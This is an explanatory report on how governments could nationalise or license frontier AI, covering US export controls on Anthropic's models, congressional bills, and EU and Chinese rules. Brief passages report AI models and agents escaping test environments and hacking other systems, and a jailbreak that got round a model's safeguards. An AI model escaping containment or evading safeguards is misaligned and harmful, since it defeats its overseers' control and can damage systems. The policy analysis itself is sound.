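# Nationalisation or strict licensing of frontier AI, and who would then shape policy and the use of resources

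## What would it mean for a government to control frontier AI?

A government can take decisions about an industry out of private hands through nationalisation or strict licensing. Nationalisation transfers full or controlling ownership of a company or industry to the state. Under strict licensing, the owners keep their companies, but nobody may train, release or sell an artificial intelligence (AI) model until a public authority approves it. Both became serious possibilities for the most capable AI systems in 2026, chiefly in the United States. In June, the US government made a company suspend access to a leading model. The same month, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that President Donald Trump and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders were both open to partial public ownership of AI companies.

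### Frontier models and the companies that build them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. General-purpose means that one model can write software, summarise a contract and look for security flaws in a network. Since the frontier keeps moving, lawmakers need a fixed test of which models fall under a rule. California's statute, as reproduced by the legal site CounselStack, uses the amount of computation and defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, uses capability instead. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it directs agencies to devise a classified benchmark of what a model can do in cyber operations,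 and the result decides whether the model counts as "covered". A developer can work out for itself whether its model meets California's test, but it is much harder for anyone outside government to tell whether a model meets the federal one.

Three American companies lead. In mid-November 2026, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Google's newest model (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). The margins are thin, and the order depends on the test. Google's previous model ranked first overall in late October, but on office-style work it scored below xAI's Grok 4.7, Meta's Muse Wonder and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of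 Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier laboratories at roughly five.

Unlike the leading American models, Kimi is open-weight, which means that anyone with suitable hardware can download its trained parameters and run it. This matters for any scheme of control because no authority can recall copies that people already have. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 Kimi was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models, while the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Four of the five open-weight developers that Lambert (2026) gives as examples in *Open Language Models* are Chinese.

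Few companies develop frontier AI, largely because it requires so much compute, the computing power used to train and run models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own little compute and, as Epoch AI notes, depend almost entirely on these cloud companies. The high cost of compute keeps newcomers out. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the largest cloud companies' capital spending would reach $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion.

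Epoch AI estimates that the top five frontier developers together probably use less than half of all AI compute, though their share may grow substantially within a few years. On these figures, a government that wanted to control frontier AI would have to deal with two small groups of companies, those that build the models and those that own the hardware.

### Six forms of control

Ownership usually includes two kinds of rights that economists treat separately: control rights, the power to decide what an asset is used for, and cash-flow rights, the right to a share of its profits, with or without a say in its use. For a frontier model, the main decisions are whether to train it, when to release it, what to charge, who may have access and what they may do with it. The table shows who makes each decision and who receives the profits under six forms of state control.

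| Form of control | Training | Release | Price | Access | Permitted use | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rules | Company | Company | Company | Company | Company | Private owners |
| Approval before release | Company, unless the licence covers training | State can refuse | Company | Company | Company, within the licence | Private owners |
| Control over customers and uses | Company | Company, to permitted customers | Company | State | State sets limits | Private owners |
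| Minority stake | Company | Company | Company | Company | Company | Private owners, with a share for the state |
| Controlling stake | State, through the board | State, through the board | State, through the board | State, through the board | State, through the board | State and any remaining private owners |
| State-run project | State | State | State | State | State | State, after paying contractors |

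The forms are listed from least to most state involvement in the company itself, but the government's power over decisions does not rise steadily in that order. For example, a small shareholding gives a government less say over a model's release than a licence does. Governments can also combine the forms, for instance by holding shares in a company whose models they license.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is a disclosure rule. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* gives the threshold for "large" as annual revenue above $500 million. The company still chooses when to release a model, and it can keep that choice even when a government test is compulsory.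 The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block the release. If the testers missed their deadline, the developer could go ahead, so the rule's strength would depend on the center having enough staff to finish on time.

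Strict licensing begins when developers need government approval to release a model, which gives the government a veto as well as a test. Under de facto licensing, the law does not require approval, but companies do not release a model without official consent. Executive Order 14409 asks developers to give the government 30 days with a new model, and the Congressional Research Service says this stops short of licensing. However, two critiques, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the American right, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left, both conclude that developers now need permission in practice.

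A government may care more about who gets a model than about whether it is released. When OpenAI introduced its GPT-5.6 models in June 2026, official pressure led it to limit initial access to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Export controls can restrict access for whole countries, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats them as a way for states with frontier laboratories to withdraw access from states without any. Government control over how models are used can also loosen a company's own limits. Anthropic had ruled out the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The US Department of War reportedly objected, and The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* interprets the resulting dispute as one over who decides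 which uses are acceptable.

A minority stake makes the state a part-owner. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has reportedly suggested that leading AI companies give US sovereign funds 5% of their equity (Moon, 2026). Parekh values Anthropic at about $1.2 trillion and OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, so 5% of the two would be worth roughly $120 billion but would carry very few votes.

A controlling stake, by contrast, would give a government power over every decision in the table, because whoever holds most of the votes can choose the board, which appoints the executives. At the same valuation, half of Anthropic alone would cost about $600 billion, before any premium to persuade shareholders to sell. A government could also gain control by compulsion, or by buying shares that carry extra votes.

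In the strongest form of control, the state runs AI development itself. Modest versions already exist. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. Such models add to what private developers offer, whereas more ambitious proposals would replace private work at the frontier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would get the most advanced chips first, and perhaps exclusively. Private developers could still build smaller models. According to the paper, the project should be more secure against espionage and have more legitimacy than companies can offer, but it would also be more bureaucratic and would concentrate development further, "from perhaps four projects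 to perhaps one".

Such a monopoly might not need a change of ownership. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) discusses a single programme to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work). It points to the US president's power to control the distribution of essential materials and facilities. A president who used this power to direct enough compute to a government project would in effect ban frontier training everywhere else.

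Soft nationalisation is state control over a company's important decisions without majority ownership, exercised through contracts, minority stakes, security rules or threats. It covers much of the range between disclosure requirements and a controlling stake. The Cairo Review argues that the United States is already on this path and will probably stay on it, because an outright takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly. It describes a similar outcome in China, reached through an older and denser set of controls. Chinese officials can steer private laboratories through model registration, procurement and the allocation of compute, so they have little need to seize a company and some reason not to, since its best researchers might leave.

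### Owning without deciding, and deciding without owning

A government can control a frontier AI model without owning any of the company that developed it. The US government owned no part of Anthropic when, in June 2026, it imposed what the Brennan Center (2026) called a chaotic federal ban on foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5. On 16 June Artificial Analysis (2026) still ranked the model first, four points ahead of the next, but listed it as unavailable. The government had used a control right of the strongest kind, while Anthropic's shareholders kept all their cash-flow rights. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* condemned the shutdown as arbitrary but accepted, as Anthropic does, that a government should be able to block unsafe releases.

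If the Treasury had instead held 5% of Anthropic in non-voting shares, it would have collected its part of any profits but could not have delayed Fable 5. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the general point that owning frontier AI is not the same as controlling it. It predicts that the US government will want control mainly where national security is at stake, in cybersecurity, weapons and denying technology to China, and will leave commercial uses more to the companies. If so, settling who owns frontier AI may determine who gets the money but not who makes the decisions.

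### Who tries to influence the decisions

If a government holds control rights over AI, interest groups will press it to approve one model, restrict another or supply a favoured customer. Interest groups are people or organisations that act together to influence public decisions, and their leverage is their ability to change those decisions by what they can give, withhold or threaten. Some hardly need to lobby, because officials will hesitate to anger a company if the government relies on its investment for growth or its models for defence. Leverage that comes from dependence on a group's investment, work or supplies is called structural power.

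Licensing gives these groups something to compete for. When few companies can get a licence, the holders may be able to charge more than they could in an open market. The extra income is a rent, meaning income above what is needed to keep a resource in its present use. Companies with a rent to protect have good reason to build close relationships with the regulator. This can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions steadily shift towards the interests of those it regulates.

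Seven groups have a large stake in how a government would use its control of frontier AI. Two of them don't fit the definition of an interest group well, but leaving them out would be misleading.

- AI developers and their investors have the models, the capital and most of the people who know how the models work.
- Suppliers of chips and energy include, for present purposes, the cloud companies that own the data centres. They can matter in unexpected ways: The Cairo Review cites public reports that Amazon's cloud division alerted officials to a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Google and Amazon also build models of their own, so they belong to the developers as well.
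- Businesses that use AI want low prices and access they can count on. A list of vetted customers divides them into those on it and those off it.
- Organised labour means trade unions, along with employees of AI companies when they act together, for example by refusing military work.
- Campaign groups range from safety advocates who want compulsory testing to opponents of any official gatekeeper. Their means are publicity, expertise and lawsuits.
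- Security agencies, the armed forces and intelligence services, are part of the state, but they have budgets and aims of their own and they compete with other departments for a say. The US National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's restricted Mythos model by early June 2026.
- Unorganised citizens vote, pay taxes and live with the results. Between elections they seldom act together, which is why they do not count as an interest group in the strict sense.

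People who disagree about state control often disagree about which of these groups would benefit most. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, predicts that under nationalisation AI firms would compete to "curry favor with government officials" and then rely on official protection. Supporters of a public project expect it to have more legitimacy than a private company, which assumes that officials would answer more to the public than to the firms and agencies they work with every day. We can't tell which expectation is right from the form of control alone, because it also depends on who influences the state once it has control.

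## How does licensing of frontier AI work, on paper and in practice?

The idea of licensing frontier AI took its present shape in July 2023, when Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly in training, that a released model is hard to keep safe, and that copies spread quickly. They therefore proposed safety standards, a requirement that developers register and report, and a public authority that could enforce the standards, if necessary by licensing the deployment or even the training of a model. They also warned that licensing could slow innovation and invite regulatory capture. Two months earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked a Senate committee for a licensing agency.

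Neither the United States nor the European Union has passed a law requiring a licence for frontier AI, but American companies began waiting for official permission in the summer of 2026.

### The choices inside a licence

A licence can attach to a developer, a training run, a finished model or a customer, and each choice leaves a gap. If an authority licenses developers, as banking regulators license banks, one review covers everything the company builds, even a model that turns out to be more dangerous than anyone foresaw. Licensing the training run allows the earliest intervention, but there is no finished model to test yet. Testers can examine a finished model, but by then thieves can steal its weights and the company's own staff may be using it. Export controls restrict who may have a model, but not the model itself. Lawmakers can also regulate the hardware. A bill in the 118th US Congress,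 which sat until January 2025, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee certain chips and rented computing as well as frontier models.

A licensing rule also needs a trigger, the fact that brings a model or company under it. Governments haven't agreed on one. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares American state bills with foreign rules and finds disagreement on definitions and scope, details that have often held up legislation. The usual trigger is training compute, because a developer knows the figure before training begins, while capability can't be tested until there is a model to test.

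But compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. California's statute sets its threshold at that number, so a licence with the same threshold would have missed models it was meant to catch. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, and if that continues, a fixed threshold will exempt stronger models every year. He also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high, so outsiders can't reliably tell which developers are over the threshold. A lower threshold would catch more of the strong models, but also many weak ones.

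Licensing also needs a standard for approving models. Under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July, the test is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. If the test compares expected values, it is lenient towards commercially valuable models. For example, a model with $50 billion in anticipated benefits and a 10% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster would pass, because the expected loss is only $10 billion. A regulator who capped the probability of disaster below 10%, whatever the benefits, would refuse it.

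Whether a model is released can depend on who bears the burden of proof, because tests of frontier AI are normally inconclusive. Under strict licensing, the developer has to show that the model is safe, so inconclusive tests keep it off the market. If the government has to show danger instead, the model is released after the same tests. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), probably no company can yet make a model that fully resists jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around its safeguards. Requiring developers to prove that their safeguards are perfect would therefore stop every release, while requiring the government to prove serious harm might stop hardly any.

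Time limits matter for a similar reason. The final American executive order allows the government 30 days to review a model, down from 90 in an early draft. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the order doesn't settle what happens if the testers haven't finished by then. They may well not have, because the civilian cybersecurity agency that shares the job has lost a third of its staff. Appeals raise the same difficulty, since a company that wins in court after six months may find that its model is out of date.

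### Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered" after consulting other officials. Developers may ask whether a model in development qualifies. They may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

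The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer limits only what that section authorises. Elsewhere, the order preserves agencies' existing statutory powers, and it creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. An agency with a suitable power of its own could still stop a release.

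Ten days later the Commerce Department did so. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter that barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 or the less restricted Mythos 5. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

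The department had used an "is informed" letter, which tells a named company that it now needs a licence to export a named product. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that Nvidia had received such letters a year earlier about chip sales to China. According to an analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, such a letter takes effect immediately, with no public comment. Export law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Although Commerce had formally licensed customers, it had in effect withdrawn two products, because a service with hundreds of millions of users couldn't sort them by nationality in an evening.

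Daily talks followed. On 26 June Commerce sent a letter allowing Mythos 5 to go to a list of named organisations, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* adds that the permission covered their foreign employees. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), also recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the department on protocols, standards and releases. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls, and Bove (2026) reported on 1 July that Fable 5 was available worldwide again. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that in return Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively look for security risks in the models and deal with them.

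As far as anyone has disclosed, OpenAI got no such letter, but it limited its launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It had planned an open launch, but on 26 June it announced that it would start with a small group of partners whose names the government had seen. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes the company calling this a "short-term step" and hoping for a repeatable process for later models. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. The request had held back OpenAI's public model for 12 days, compared with the 18 days that a legal order had kept Anthropic's offline.

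The repeatable process was due on 1 August, and the White House says it finished the framework that day, but it has not published it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a review of certain models whose developers keep the code private, with no public account of its terms, participants or legal basis. On 1 September the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued three White House and cabinet offices and the Treasury under the Freedom of Information Act and asked for a preliminary injunction. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found in mid-October that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether companies may share models with foreign governments. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

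### Licensing without a statute

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the June letter the preclearance regime that the executive order had disclaimed, with less process than the voluntary scheme. The Center for American Progress argues that no single step created a licensing system, but that once Commerce had shown what it could do to Anthropic, every later request carried an implied threat. OpenAI's conduct fits this account but doesn't prove it, since a company might also cooperate because it shares the government's worries or wants government contracts.

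The critics' deeper complaint is that secret standards give officials too much discretion. A regulator with published criteria has to treat like cases alike, or at least explain why it hasn't, but outsiders can't hold officials to a standard they can't see. The Center for American Progress fears that a president could use a secret standard to favour a company in which he had invested, or to demand changes in what a model tells its users. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon over a separate matter, which made it easy to suspect retaliation. Allies of the administration deny any connection.

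The government bases its case on national security. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models. Mythos is unusually good at finding software flaws, which helps a hospital or bank repair its systems but would also help an attacker shut them down. If officials learn that a safeguard has failed, weeks of public consultation would give hostile services time to exploit the failure. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have acted against Mythos, and that a president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily.

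Anthropic disputes the facts of the case more than the principle. It said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. According to Anthropic, those flaws were minor and already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. If that is accurate, recalling Fable 5 took little capability away from a foreign intelligence service. The libertarian Cato Institute reasonably infers that a government convinced of the danger should have restricted the rival models as well. Officials may have evidence they can't release, but judging by the public evidence, their choice of which model to restrict is the weakest part of their case.

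A president can direct federal agencies by executive order but can't use one to create a new duty for private companies. The Supreme Court held in the 1952 steel seizure case that such power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Commerce therefore needed a statute for its legal authority, and it cited two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other covers military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries.

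The second provision is an odd fit, according to an essay in the Harvard Law Review. It covers countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, yet the letter shut out every foreigner, and Commerce didn't explain which military uses the models enabled. The essay also identifies a possible defence for Anthropic, which is that the export rules exempt software that is already widely available. The lawyers Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, quoted by the Cato Institute, doubt that the framework suits AI at all. The framework assumes that a known sender passes fixed information to a known recipient, whereas a model produces endless new output for strangers.

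Lawfare's analysis is more favourable to the government and finds the legal basis at least plausible on its face. The export statute also exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that companies normally use to challenge a regulator, so a challenger would have started at a disadvantage. Six days after the letter, the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) asked Commerce to account for what it called a significant new use of its powers. Commerce then withdrew the controls, which left their legal basis untested and the same powers available for future use.

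Export law has limits as a licensing tool, even if using it this way is lawful. It covers transfers to foreigners, so a developer that could verify its users' nationality might keep serving Americans. It also does little to control open-weight models, and Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings leave only a narrow path for regulating them at all. The president cannot create a lasting substitute by decree because, as the Brennan Center notes, only Congress can establish and fund an independent authority to test and license models.

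### What Congress has proposed

Three proposals from 2026 would create a legal power to stop a model. None is known to require developers to get approval before every release.

| Proposal | Approval before release | Power to stop a model | Who would hold it | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (House) | Not required | Temporary suspension or restriction for imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Introduced 23 July |
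| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | Not required | Orders to slow, suspend or shut down a model | Department of Homeland Security | Introduced 23 July |
| Senate draft | Not settled | Refusal of release for certain models judged unsafe | Not settled | No published text by 14 September |

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed bill. The Republican Jay Obernolte sponsors it, and its five original cosponsors include the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill requires a licence only for auditors. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years must hire a licensed "independent verification organization". If the auditors conclude that a model poses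 an imminent catastrophic risk, they have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary of commerce. Smaller developers have lighter duties, the lightest of which is to publish a report on each new frontier model.

Private auditors may not be the best choice. The Institute for Security and Technology, writing about an earlier framework, doubted the value of building a private testing industry from scratch for so few laboratories, when government testers might be faster and more independent. Private auditors could also come to depend on the companies they check. To guard against this, the FRONTIER Act includes conflict-of-interest rules and an annual report to Congress on the auditors' independence.

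Under the bill, the secretary can block a frontier model by issuing an emergency order that suspends its development, release or internal use, either entirely or for particular groups of users. In urgent cases the secretary can issue a provisional order without warning, which lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and the government must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.

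Had these rules applied in June, Anthropic would have received stated reasons, a description of any corrective action that could end the order, and a deadline. But the hearing takes place within the Commerce Department, and until the secretary issues a final order, courts may hear only constitutional claims. An 18-day suspension could begin and end before any court considered whether the evidence justified it.

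The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This is meant to prevent licensing by letter, but it has two gaps. First, an official who cited espionage, or the diversion of a model to a foreign army, could argue that the restriction rested on other grounds. Second, the rule applies only to models above 10²⁶ operations. If Kaplan's figures are right, many of the strongest models fall below that threshold, unless fine-tuning, which the bill also counts, takes them over it. The bill would give the secretary no emergency power over those models and would not stop officials from going back to export controls. The regulator couldn't fix this, because the FRONTIER Act allows it to raise the threshold but not to lower it.

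The AI Kill Switch Act is blunter than this. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models that the government considers too dangerous. Developers would have to build the technical means to obey. The department would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The bill followed OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had escaped a test and caused a security incident. The incident is better evidence for a fast emergency power than anything officials published about Fable, but it also shows a weakness in approval before release, because a model can do harm while its developer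 is still testing it.

The Senate draft comes closest to strict licensing. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models, and companies could challenge that decision in federal court. The negotiators still disagreed about how much power the government should have and who should run the tests. The usefulness of the power to block will depend largely on who runs the tests, because officials can hardly refuse a model they cannot judge independently.

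Both the Senate draft and the FRONTIER Act would override state law. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that the FRONTIER Act would do so only on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, while an earlier draft was much broader. Transparency and incident reporting are the core of California's SB 53, which does not require outside audits.

Congress has moved slowly on AI bills. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that a member was still pressing for a committee session on the act in late August. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The midterm elections then gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by the end of the current Congress lapses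 and has to be reintroduced.

The plans for the new House that emerged in November concern investigation more than licensing. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) tells companies to expect inquiries early in the new Congress and to check that their voluntary commitments match what they tell lawmakers and regulators. That advice applies to promises like the ones Anthropic made to get its models back. Transformer judged after the election that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but President Trump would still have to sign it. Any of these bills would replace an arrangement that leaves the administration almost free to decide case by case.

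### Europe and China

The European Union's regulator can block a model, but developers do not need its approval beforehand. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The law presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk, which the developer must assess and reduce. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and it can raise or lower the threshold. The European rule is therefore much less vulnerable to the problem that Kaplan describes.

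The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can contest its decisions in the EU's courts. A model goes on sale unless the Commission intervenes.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, which may be the first serious test of the AI Act. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission can police what a company sells in Europe but has little power over what happens in its laboratories,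 where these incidents began.

China requires official clearance before a company launches a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, the company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under the technical standard that accompanied the measures in 2024, the company prepares at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. It also prepares at least 500 questions that the model ought to refuse, and the model must refuse 95% of them. The first category of content that companies must screen out is violations of "core socialist values".

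China's regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025, so prior approval need not stop releases. But the system licenses services offered to the public, and judges them mainly by the content they produce. The measures exempt an organisation that develops a model without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train a model as good at hacking as Mythos and use it internally without applying for registration under the measures.

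## How could a government take over an AI company?

Licensing lets a government stop a company from releasing a model, but not force it to build one or hand over one it has already built. To do that, a government needs to own the company or have some other power to command it. No American statute provides for nationalising an AI company. An administration would have to persuade Congress to buy or take the shares, or rely only on the powers it already has over defence production and federal contracts.

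### Purchase and compulsory acquisition

The simplest way is to buy the company. Congress appropriates the money and an agency makes the shareholders an offer. If they refuse, the agency can use eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public use without the owner's consent, but only where Congress has authorised it. The Fifth Amendment entitles the owners to "just compensation", which normally means fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Most eminent domain cases concern land, but the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property too, so a government that took only a model's weights would probably still owe the developer money.

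At Parekh's valuations, Anthropic and OpenAI together would cost about $2.45 trillion, roughly a third of what the federal government spends in a year. The government would also take on their commitments to buy compute, which Parekh puts at more than $1.6 trillion. It could try to renegotiate them, but without compute the companies couldn't train or run their models. Google's models would be harder to buy, because the laboratory that makes them is part of a much larger company.

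The price also depends heavily on the date. A funding round in March valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). Parekh's later figure of $1.25 trillion is almost 50% higher. A government might be tempted to lower the price first by restricting a company's models or cancelling its contracts. Courts generally disregard a fall in value caused by the acquisition itself, but the owners would have to show that the earlier measures were part of the acquisition. Congress could let the government take possession before the price is settled. Litigation would then not delay government control, but taxpayers would have to pay an amount that was unknown at the time of the takeover.

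### Orders under the Defense Production Act

A government can command a company for much less than it would cost to buy it. The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the US president require a company to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before any others. The government pays for what it orders, and the owners keep the company. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, and a separate part of the Act lets the government make loans and purchases to expand production. Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them.

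The Defense Production Act suits goods that a company already makes. jhallard, who worked for several years on the technical side of a frontier laboratory, notes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that governments have used it for metals, medical supplies and strategic minerals. An order for priority access to an existing model would be fairly similar. An order to retrain the model so that it no longer refuses certain requests would be much harder to defend. It is unclear whether the Act can compel a company to make a new product, and officials can't specify exactly what a training run should produce. The company could also argue that forcing it to change what its model says violates the First Amendment. The government couldn't use the Act to order researchers to stay either, because its priority power excludes contracts of employment.

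Courts can block a US president who seizes companies without legal authority, as the steel seizure case showed. In April 1952, with a strike about to stop wartime steel production, President Harry Truman ordered the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running them on the government's behalf. Within two months the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no authority to seize the mills. At the time, the Defense Production Act let the president requisition property under certain conditions, but Truman hadn't met them, and Congress let that power lapse in 1953. Some older mobilisation laws still let the government seize plants that refuse military orders. But Congress wrote them for factories, and the government would have to persuade a court that they also cover an AI laboratory.

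### Pressure through contracts

In 2026 the Pentagon threatened Anthropic's business to try to make the AI company change its terms. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the military used the model.

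That autumn the Pentagon asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law was written without anticipating the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the armed forces, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The court later remarked that using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security rather than as a threat to it.

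At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. This boycott threatened far more than the Pentagon's own contract. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic gave evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

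Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On 27 August the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a hearing and gone beyond what the procurement law allows. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum, and it had since abandoned most of it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

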